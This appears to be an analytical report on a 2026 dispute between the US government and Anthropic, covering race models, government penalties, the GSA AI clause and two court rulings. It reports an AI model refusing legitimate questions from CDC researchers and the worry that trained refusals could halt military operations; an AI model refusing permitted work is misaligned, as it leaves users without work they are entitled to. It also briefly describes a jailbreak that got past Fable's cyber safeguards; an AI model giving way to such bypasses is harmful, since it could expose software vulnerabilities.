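Christensen notes that the traveller has to intend the death to earn the jellybeans, whereas an arms dealer gets paid even if rebels destroy the weapons on delivery. A developer that signs an all-lawful-purposes term is closer to the dealer, since its revenue may not depend on anyone using the model for surveillance. Christensen still thinks it may be exploitative to treat other people's vulnerability as a chance to profit. He also argues that arms sales can harm the victims through what they express, in addition to the physical harm, and that a rival's sale would not simply replace this expressive harm.

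In *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2007) argues that an accomplice always contributes causally, by making a difference to what the main wrongdoer does. On this view, a developer is not complicit in a surveillance programme merely because it sells to the department that runs it. If its model produces a list of protesters for the programme, it has plausibly contributed, although the availability of a rival model makes it harder to say what difference it made. Gardner sympathises with the view that preventing wrongdoing is everyone's concern, whoever commits it, but he adds that people can usually prevent their own wrongs more easily than other people's. Similarly, a developer can control its own contract more easily than its rival's.

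Avoiding complicity gives a company a reason to refuse even when q is 1, but refusing doesn't help the protesters if a rival supplies the list. In the starting example, avoiding complicity would have to be worth more than 300 to the company for it to gain by holding alone.

### What models of AI races add

Most of the formal literature concerns competition to build AI quickly rather than demands from a customer. Askell and colleagues ask when companies will keep up an acceptable level of investment in safety if cutting it would let them move faster. They call keeping it up cooperation and cutting it defection, which gives a table of the same form as the one above. They identify five conditions that favour cooperation, and each has a counterpart in a dispute over usage limits:

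- Companies trust each other to cooperate, as when each is sure that the other will hold.
- Cooperation by all brings large gains, which corresponds to a high b.
- A company that cooperates alone loses little, which requires a low P or a high r.
- A company that defects alone gains little, which corresponds to a low x.
- Defection by all is costly, for example because the public turns against the whole industry.

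Their analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they say may not be true in AI. It also treats companies as driven only by profit. They consider this a pessimistic simplification and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

The government plays a different role in a dispute over usage limits than in the case Askell and colleagues consider. They expect regulation and liability to make defection less attractive, and suggest that such rules explain why drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety. But when the government is the customer demanding that a limit be removed, it rewards companies that accept and may punish those that refuse. Developers then have to keep cooperating under pressure from the institution that would normally enforce their cooperation.

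The law also limits cooperation between rivals. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that laboratories work together on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom, and Askell and colleagues say that such collaboration must comply with antitrust law. An agreement to refuse a buyer's terms would probably be harder to defend than joint research, because the buyer could call it a boycott. Developers may therefore have to use public statements to show one another that they will refuse.

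*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e (enmity) measures how much a team minds a rival's success.

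If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. With two teams and e = 0.5, it falls to zero. If two teams with e = 1 instead know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking.

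The results on numbers and enmity carry over fairly well. A government with more potential suppliers is more likely to find one that accepts, and a developer that dreads its rival's success will find it harder to refuse a contract that the rival might then win. The result on information carries over less easily, because in the refusal game, knowing that a rival will refuse can make it safe to refuse as well.

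Recent models leave more room for restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety advances at a fixed speed g. The firms' top speed is 1, and g is less than that. Once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the disaster risk along a racing path as a single number, the effective hazard, and find three ranges when firms respond only to the current state of the race:

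- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent joint restraint is not.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both are stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and all-out racing is not.

In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Against a rival that always races, a leader earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit rate if it races from the start, and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then resumes racing. Both firms would do better if both slowed down, but a firm that expects its rival to race should race too. This closely resembles the refusal game with its starting values.

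Fudenberg and Koh's result depends on a disaster that destroys both firms' profits. Mass surveillance would mainly harm the people being watched, and the supplier might keep profiting from it for years. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into discounting of the future, the hazard a firm imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. In many disputed government uses, the developer bears little of the hazard but still competes for the prize. The mechanism that produces restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model would then be weak, and companies would keep their limits mainly because of conscience, reputation or law.

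Other recent work makes similar simplifications. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead two countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence, in a model where the loser of a safe race may get much of what the winner gets. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players and a rate of safety progress that neither controls, and acknowledges that a real race may include more players. Neither model includes a customer that can punish restraint.

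Experiments give some evidence about how people behave in such games. In each round of the race described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe choice advances a company by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, but the unsafe choice adds to the chance that the company will lose everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded to their opponent's previous choice and were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. If companies behave the same way, a developer that trails in revenue or government business would be the most likely to accept a demand. But they may not, because companies have boards, employees and public reputations to consider, and participants in an experiment do not.

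### What the simple game omits

Because companies deal with the government repeatedly, they can have reason to keep refusing even when x is high. Suppose two companies face the demand every year with x = 150, and each will accept permanently once the other has. Accepting earns a company an extra 50 this year and costs it 100 in every later year. The company is therefore better off refusing if it values each year's income at more than a third of the previous year's. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find conditions under which the threat of a future race can sustain restraint now.

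This works only if companies can see what their rivals have done. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when firms' internal capabilities stay hidden for a time, restraint at intermediate levels of risk survives only if the delay is short enough. Classified contracts create a similar problem. Companies also rarely face a simple choice between holding and accepting. OpenAI claims it signed a contract and kept its limits, but a rival that cannot read the full contract may not know whether OpenAI held. A cautious company could then accept because it wrongly believes its rival conceded.

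A company also has to guess r and P before it refuses. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that it remains unclear whether Anthropic's commercial gains will make up for its lost government revenue. The average penalty can also mislead. A penalty that is equally likely to be 0 or 300 averages 150, but a company that could not survive losing 300 would be right to fear it more than a certain penalty of 150.

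The largest omission is the government's strategy. The game treats P as fixed, but a government that expects to negotiate with many suppliers may choose a penalty that costs it more than the contract is worth, in order to warn the others. With the starting values, if P rose from 150 to 1,000, a company would need to be about 97% confident that its rival would hold, up from 88%, before holding itself. A company certain that its rival would hold would still hold, because the penalty applies only to a company that holds alone.

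A government could also penalise companies that refuse together. Each would then earn 300 minus the penalty, compared with 260 for accepting while the other refused. Any penalty above 40 would break up joint refusal, so the government could withhold a little more than a fifth of the contract's value to achieve this.

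## The penalties a government can impose

The refusal game treated the penalty as a single number, but a real government chooses among penalties that differ in whom they bind and how much procedure they require. US officials have used or threatened eight of them against AI developers. If the government ends a contract, the company loses one customer, but an export order can take its product away from people who have never dealt with the government.

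### Ending contracts and stopping federal use

Standard federal contracts let the government terminate for convenience, which means whenever officials decide that doing so serves the government's interest. The contracting officer gives written notice, which can take effect the same day. The government pays for finished work and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not the profit the supplier expected. If the supplier has broken the contract, officials can terminate for default and charge it the extra cost of buying elsewhere, though they must often give it a chance to fix the problem first. A refusal is not a breach, so officials would normally respond by terminating for convenience. The $200 million agreement that the Department of War cancelled was an "other transaction", a flexible form of defence deal outside most procurement rules, so its own terms determined how it could end.

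The president directs the executive branch, so he can order every federal agency to drop a supplier. No statute sets conditions or a procedure for such an order, and it can take effect within hours, as Trump's did in February. It binds agencies but not private companies.

Debarment is the established way to shut a supplier out of the whole government. An official must find a cause, such as fraud or a serious breach of contract, and the company gets notice and normally 30 days to respond. A debarment usually lasts no more than three years. Trump's order did not follow this procedure.

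### Excluding a supplier as a security risk

Section 3252 lets the Secretary of War and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems. These systems, as the law defines them, handle intelligence, military command, weapons and similar work, but not routine administration such as payroll. A secretary can use this power when there is a risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. The secretary must find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must notify committees of Congress. The statute does not require the secretary to warn the supplier, so the exclusion can take effect as soon as the finding and notices are ready. The secretary can also order contractors to keep the supplier out of their subcontracts for these systems.

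FASCSA gives a similar power to the head of any agency. It covers information technology in general, including cloud services, and the risk can come from "any person", so the agency doesn't have to identify a hostile power. According to Mondaq, the D.C. Circuit's reading means that a model's ordinary training and safety guardrails can count as manipulation if they might disrupt the government's use of the model.

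The FASCSA procedure is slower. The agency's chief acquisition and information officers must jointly recommend exclusion, and the supplier then has 30 days to respond before the agency head decides. In an urgent case, the agency head can act first and hear the supplier afterwards. The Department of War did not give Anthropic the required advance notice, but the D.C. Circuit treated the omission as harmless.

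Two standard contract clauses apply a FASCSA order to contractors. One requires a bidder to make a "reasonable inquiry" before stating that it will not use the excluded product. The other bans the product from work on the contract and requires the contractor to check a federal database periodically and report any use it discovers. According to Mondaq, contractors do not have to remove Claude or certify its absence until a contracting officer directs them to in writing. Hegseth used both statutes against Anthropic in March.

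### Pressure on contractors and compulsory supply

Neither exclusion statute lets a secretary ban all commercial activity with a supplier, so Hegseth's post on X had no legal trigger or procedure behind it. But a contractor that depends on the department may obey anyway, because it could lose a contract worth far more than the software if it keeps using Claude. Such pressure takes effect as soon as contractors hear of the order, and it may continue after lawyers explain that the order applies only to defence work.

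Under the Defense Production Act, the president, or an official acting for him, can require a company to accept an order that he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence, and to fill it before other customers' orders. The company has a short deadline to accept or reject the order, gets no hearing, and commits a crime if it wilfully refuses.

The regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer that will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold Claude without the two limits and that they were among its regular terms. The government could have replied that it wanted the same Claude Gov models with the two limits deleted from the contract. That reply would be weaker if the department also needed Anthropic to retrain the models, because the retrained version would look much more like a new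 product.

Hegseth threatened in February to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic but did not do so. The Biden administration had used the act's information-gathering powers to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests. Forcing a developer to supply a model would be a much larger step and would leave the developer unable to refuse.

### The June 2026 export restrictions

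Export controls normally apply to items on public lists, but the Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, confidentially telling it that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes how the department used one against Anthropic in June 2026. The letter bound the company immediately and required no hearing.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Fable was the public version, while Mythos was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed and was limited to certain users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude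 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, as Fortune (2026) reported the next day.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood someone had shown officials a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*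 (Roytburg, 2026) reports that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for any model built to write secure code.

The government still had some reason for concern. Anthropic had initially limited access to Mythos because the model was skilled at exploiting software flaws, and the company conceded in its statement that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. If Fable's safeguards failed completely, the public would have something close to Mythos. The dispute was over whether one narrow bypass justified recalling a model that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people could use.

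The legal basis was also much narrower than the order. Commerce cited a rule on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in a set of countries that includes China and Russia, but the licence requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, so Canadian programmers lost access as well as Chinese intelligence officers. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

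Both grounds depended on treating access to a model as an export. Harvard Law Review considers this a stretch, because users receive only answers, not the model's weights or source code. Under the rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program does not count as an export, even though an expert might laboriously reconstruct the source code. Commerce could respond that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that three official opinions between 2009 and 2014 treated remote access to software as outside the controls, and that a bill before Congress would give Commerce the power it claimed to have already. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

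Lutnick began to lift the restrictions on 26 June by letting selected "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June he removed the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* reports that, under the terms Lutnick listed, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

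### Was the export order connected to the earlier dispute?

Some evidence suggests a connection. Two days after the order, Hegseth boasted in a post that his department had thrown Anthropic out "forever" and that every passing day proved this right. The Commerce Department had imposed a severe measure without warning over a capability that Anthropic says rival models shared, and no reports describe a similar order against those rivals. A government already hostile to the company might have been quicker to assume the worst. But Hegseth did not run the Commerce Department, and his post shows only that he welcomed the order.

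There is also good evidence for a separate cause. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the warning came from Amazon. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, so it had a financial reason not to invent a problem, although it also sold competing models. The concern was cybersecurity, not autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the terms Lutnick announced did not include lifting Anthropic's limits on either use. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and did not allege retaliation in its statement.

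OpenAI's treatment is probably the most useful comparison. That same month, the White House asked it to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners, even though OpenAI had signed an agreement with the Department of War. A company could therefore face restrictions on a powerful model without quarrelling with the department. But OpenAI received only a request, about an unreleased model, whereas Anthropic received a binding order that forced it to recall Fable. Timing may explain the difference, since Fable was already public and officials could still ask OpenAI to wait.

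The available evidence suggests that a security scare triggered the government's response, though it doesn't rule out that the earlier dispute made that response harsher. Internal records could help settle this by showing whether Commerce considered asking Anthropic for voluntary limits first, and whether Department of War officials helped choose the order. Mint reports that Anthropic, in its share prospectus, lists the designation and the export restrictions among the government actions that could hurt its business, and warns that similar actions could happen again.

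### Investigations

An agency needs much less evidence to open an investigation than to impose a penalty. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can order a company to produce documents and answer questions. If the company refuses, the commission has to ask a court to enforce the order. An investigation places legal obligations only on those who receive its demands, but it can take years, during which the company has to pay lawyers and answer worried customers.

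Mint reports that the commission is investigating AI firms, including Anthropic. Because the investigation covers the whole industry, it is weak evidence of retaliation. The commission had also demanded information from Anthropic, OpenAI and their large investors in January 2024, long before the dispute. In February, Trump threatened Anthropic alone with civil and criminal consequences, but the threat led to no known prosecution.

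### Which uses each measure reaches

Suppose an engineering firm uses Claude to write software for a military command system, review contracts for a bank, and run the firm's own payroll. The firm buys Claude commercially, so its access doesn't depend on any contract between Anthropic and the government.

| Measure | Military software | Work for the bank | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending Anthropic's own contract | No | No | No |
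| Stop order to federal agencies | Only if the delivered software contains Claude | No | No |
| Section 3252 | Yes, once the department directs the firm to exclude Claude | No | No |
| FASCSA | Yes, once the order is part of the contract | No | No |
| Hegseth's post, read literally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defense Production Act | Could delay service | Could delay service | Could delay service |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, for those models | Yes, for those models | Yes, for those models |
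| Investigation of Anthropic | No | No | No |

Under the FASCSA clauses, an engineer who uses Claude to write test code for the command system is using it to perform the contract, even if the finished software does not contain Claude. The firm can still lawfully use Claude for its bank work and payroll, but it should be ready to document that it keeps those uses separate. A firm of 20 people may find it cheaper to drop Claude altogether, in which case Anthropic would also lose the firm's unrelated business.

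If a federal agency such as the Treasury took the bank's place, the president's stop order could affect that work too. The Defense Production Act would not forbid any of the three uses, but it would require Anthropic to serve the government first if the company were short of computing capacity.

The export order affected all three of the firm's uses even if every employee was American, because Anthropic had shut the models down for everyone. The firm could still switch to Opus 4.8 the same evening. FASCSA covers fewer of the firm's activities, but it bars every Anthropic model where it applies.

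### Purchase rules and the General Services Administration clause

A government can get much the same result without acting against a particular company. If its standard contract requires suppliers to allow all lawful uses, a developer that keeps its limits cannot bid, and the government does not have to name it as a security risk. This makes retaliation harder to prove. General rules also help suppliers, who can read the terms in advance and know that their rivals face the same ones. Hegseth's January instruction set such a rule for defence contracts.

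The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, proposed something similar for its own contracts. It released the draft on 6 March 2026, according to the law firm Venable (2026). *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026) would give the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and prohibit the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

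That ban on refusals would have required a developer to switch off filters that enforced its own policies, but it did not require the supplier to retrain its model or change the weights. It is unclear what the developer would have had to do about refusals that came from training. The draft also overrode suppliers' commercial terms and made a contractor responsible for the compliance of any developer whose model it used. But an agency and a supplier could agree to change the licence for a particular order, so a usage limit might have survived if the agency wanted the product enough.

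Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places the draft after the government's break with Anthropic. But the clause is dated February and its wording resembles Hegseth's January instruction, so GSA may well have started writing it before the break, as part of a general policy.

Contractors objected to the draft, and GSA published a revised version on 17 June. The law firm Jenner & Block reported that GSA had removed both the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals. The new licence covered only the purposes and scope of each contract or order, and only the commercially available features needed to fulfil it.

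GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, effective 19 October. It is a class deviation, a departure from the agency's regulations that operates as policy until GSA withdraws it or adopts a formal rule. Neither Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) nor Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports the return of a general lawful-use licence. Both describe a clause that is mostly narrower than the June version, so the final clause almost certainly does not include the licence.

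The government nevertheless kept some powers. The clause still overrides suppliers' commercial agreements, so a contract that described a use forbidden by a supplier's usage policy would probably override that policy. A supplier can protect itself by declining to sign such a contract. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* notes that the government may now suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed performance problems.

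The government may also test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could use this phrase to reject suppliers whose models produce answers the officials dislike. An official could punish a refusal by using the suspension power, which would attract less publicity than a supply-chain finding. The clause generally applies only when the government is buying a product in which a language model is a material feature, so it would not cover the engineering firm's payroll or its internal use of Claude for the bank. It also leaves Hegseth's instruction for defence contracts in place.

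### Powers in China, the UK and the EU

Chinese law gives a developer the least room to refuse. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical help to the police and state security agencies. Companies that offer generative AI to the public may also have to undergo a security assessment and register with the regulator before launch. Officials can therefore withhold permission from an uncooperative developer without finding that it is a security risk.

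In the UK, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers, with a judicial commissioner's approval, send telecommunications operators secret notices that require them to assist the authorities or maintain technical capabilities. The Act defines operators broadly, but it is uncertain how far the definition covers AI developers. The Procurement Act 2023 is closer to FASCSA, since ministers can put a supplier on a debarment list for national security reasons after investigating and notifying it. Outside an emergency, the UK has no close counterpart to the priority orders of the Defense Production Act.

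The EU's main powers push developers towards more safeguards. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall could have much the same effect as the June export order, but the Commission would normally have to hear the developer first. The act does not cover AI systems used only for military or national security purposes, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. A demand to lift a limit on military use would therefore come from a national government under its own law. France, for example, can requisition goods and services when the country faces a serious threat.

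## What US courts have allowed and forbidden

Anthropic went to two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. A company that receives notice of a FASCSA exclusion has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. Section 3252 has no such rule, so a challenge to a designation under it starts in a district court, as do challenges to Trump's order and Hegseth's post on X. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. It won in California in August and lost in Washington in September. Both decisions stand because the courts ruled on different designations.

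### The California case

The California case went to Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco. The court's *Preliminary Injunction Order* of 26 March barred federal agencies from applying or enforcing Trump's order, Hegseth's post or the Section 3252 designation while the case continued. It did not require the Department of War to use Claude, and the department could still move to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

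On 27 August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Anthropic summary judgment on its free speech claim, its due process claim and most of its statutory claims. Summary judgment decides a case without a trial when nobody disputes the facts that matter.

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without that motive, not merely that it could have.

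The government argued that the case involved only a bargaining position, not speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had explained its two limits to the department and to the public, and the proper use of AI in war and surveillance is a matter of public concern. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter others.

Most of the evidence of motive came from the officials' own words. In their posts, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Both said that Anthropic had tried to strong-arm the department. The private talks had been polite, so Lin took the accusation to refer to public pressure. In his risk analysis, Michael faulted Anthropic because it had "opted to publicly spat with DoW". Lin also thought that announcing the punishment on social media, before the formal process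 had begun, made little sense except to make an example of the company.

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. Lin found nothing in the record to support this. The two limits had applied for two years while the department praised Claude and cleared Anthropic for classified work, and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the press reported the dispute. She also concluded that signing would not have protected the company, because the government claimed that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. That inference is less convincing, because Hegseth had told Amodei on 24 February that signing would protect it.

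Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or customer. Under the test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a case about a teacher, they weigh the speaker's interest against the government's interest in running its operations. Lin held that this test did not apply because forbidding private companies to deal with one another is an exercise of sovereign power, not a purchasing decision. She added that Anthropic would have won even under that test, because the measures went far beyond what any risk of a tampered model would justify. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether officials could end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president.

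The due process claim concerned the lack of warning. When the government damages a company's reputation and also takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal contracts, it must normally let the company respond first. Lin thought a hearing would have been useful because Michael had written that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, and the company could have explained that it had no means of doing so. She saw no urgency that justified skipping this step, since the department decides when to install a new model.

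Lin held that Section 3252 covers covert acts by an adversary, not a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. Lawfare had made a similar argument, noting that Congress passed the law after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into classified networks. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

The department had also broken its own procedures. Hegseth was required to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he discussed none in his six identical letters to committees. Departmental rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic, and dated it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. In a court declaration of 17 March, he warned that the company might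 shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order exceeded his authority under the separation of powers. She also ruled for five agencies, including NASA, on one statutory claim because the record did not show that they had made final decisions. She left the terms of relief to a separate order, but held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the designation and Hegseth's ban set aside. The National Law Review reports that the court granted the injunction. The department can still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

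### The Washington case

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 11 March to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while the court heard the case. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the order, which described a refusal by Anthropic as the "impetus" for the exclusion.

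The panel did agree to hear the case quickly. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth. Anthropic had meanwhile asked the department to reconsider. The D.C. Circuit docket shows that the company had received the answer by 4 June and the court added a second petition to the case later that month.

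On 25 September the court rejected both petitions by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it and Henderson dissented.

The majority's reading of FASCSA depends on how the statute's definition of supply-chain risk differs from Section 3252's. Section 3252 refers to "an adversary" who may "otherwise subvert" a system, while FASCSA refers to "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. "Any person" includes an American supplier with good intentions. The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports.

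On this reading, ordinary training can count as manipulation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and that it would resolve ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

The majority found "ample support" for the decision. Anthropic had acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude, and Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Steptoe reports that the court also relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down unexpectedly and causing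 an operation to fail.

This worry is reasonable because trained refusals can be imprecise. The department could read Anthropic's two limits in the contract, but it could not learn from the contract whether Claude might also refuse a legitimate question about a pathogen or a missile. However, the California record weakens the link between this worry and the disputed limits. For military users, those limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. The monitoring software in Claude Gov could score prompts but not block them. The risk of a sudden refusal therefore came from the model's training, and every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

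The court excused the department's failure to give Anthropic advance notice as a harmless error, meaning that it did not affect the outcome. This is easier to accept because the department later reconsidered the exclusion, with Anthropic's objections in hand, and kept it. But officials may find it harder to abandon a decision they have already announced and defended in court than to drop a proposal.

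The constitutional claims failed too. According to Steptoe, the majority held that the department satisfied due process by promptly giving Anthropic its decision and reasons, then a fair chance to contest them. On free speech, the majority accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the department had acted against the company, but found no causal connection between the speech and the action. It concluded that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, and that the department was entitled to exclude a supplier for that reason.

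Henderson dissented on statutory grounds, arguing that FASCSA, like Section 3252, requires malicious intent, so Hegseth had no power to use it against Anthropic. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk.

The wording of FASCSA gives her position some support. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions, and courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the earlier items. "Any person" may then mean that the saboteur can be anyone, including a disgruntled American employee, without changing what counts as sabotage. Being open about a restriction also matters in practice, because a buyer who knows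 about it can test for it or choose another product.

The majority's best reply is that Congress wrote "adversary" in one law and "any person" in the other, and that a model that stops working in combat is equally dangerous whatever its maker intended. But the majority's reading is very broad. If trained restrictions are enough, the department could use FASCSA against almost any AI developer, and a developer's main protection would be the department's willingness to accept its model's behaviour. The National Law Review warns that the ruling may turn FASCSA into a tool against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants.

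### Where the rulings conflict

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California decision. That is true of the statutes but not of the constitutional questions.

| Question | California | Washington | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes, under Section 3252 | No, under FASCSA | The statutes |
| Did the evidence show a risk? | No basis to suspect sabotage | Yes, that built-in restrictions could disrupt operations | Mostly the statutes |
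| Did the procedural errors matter? | Yes, better information might have changed the decision | No, the error was harmless | Partly the steps that officials missed |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes | No, a prompt chance to respond afterwards was enough | Conflicting views of due process |
| Did Anthropic's speech cause the penalty? | Yes | No, the refused contract term did | Conflicting views of motive |

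The courts could agree on every fact about Claude and still disagree about risk. A model that might refuse a lawful order is unreliable, and under the Washington majority's reading of FASCSA that is enough, even though the model's maker is not a saboteur. The courts also described one incident differently. The majority's evidence that Anthropic objected to an operation is weaker than it sounds if that operation is the one an Anthropic executive had asked about, because Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

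The conflict over due process is sharper, partly because Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's own cases. On 18 August the D.C. Circuit had ruled that the Pentagon should have let Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, respond before putting it on a list of Chinese military companies. The court said it could not presume that an earlier response would have made no difference. The next day Anthropic sent the panel a letter about a new decision, very probably this one. The panel may have distinguished the cases because the Pentagon had reconsidered Anthropic's exclusion, but it is still odd for an American company to get less protection against government action without warning than a company on a list of Chinese military companies.

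The courts also disagree about speech, although they were reviewing different measures. Lin considered all three together, including the ban that would have stopped a boot supplier from using Claude for its payroll. The D.C. Circuit considered only an exclusion from defence contracts. A court could consistently hold that the narrow exclusion followed from the refused term and that the wider bans were punishment. But Lin also found the Section 3252 designation retaliatory, and Hegseth signed it on the same day as the FASCSA designation, relying on the same analysis by Michael. It is hard to see how Anthropic's speech could have motivated one designation and not the other.

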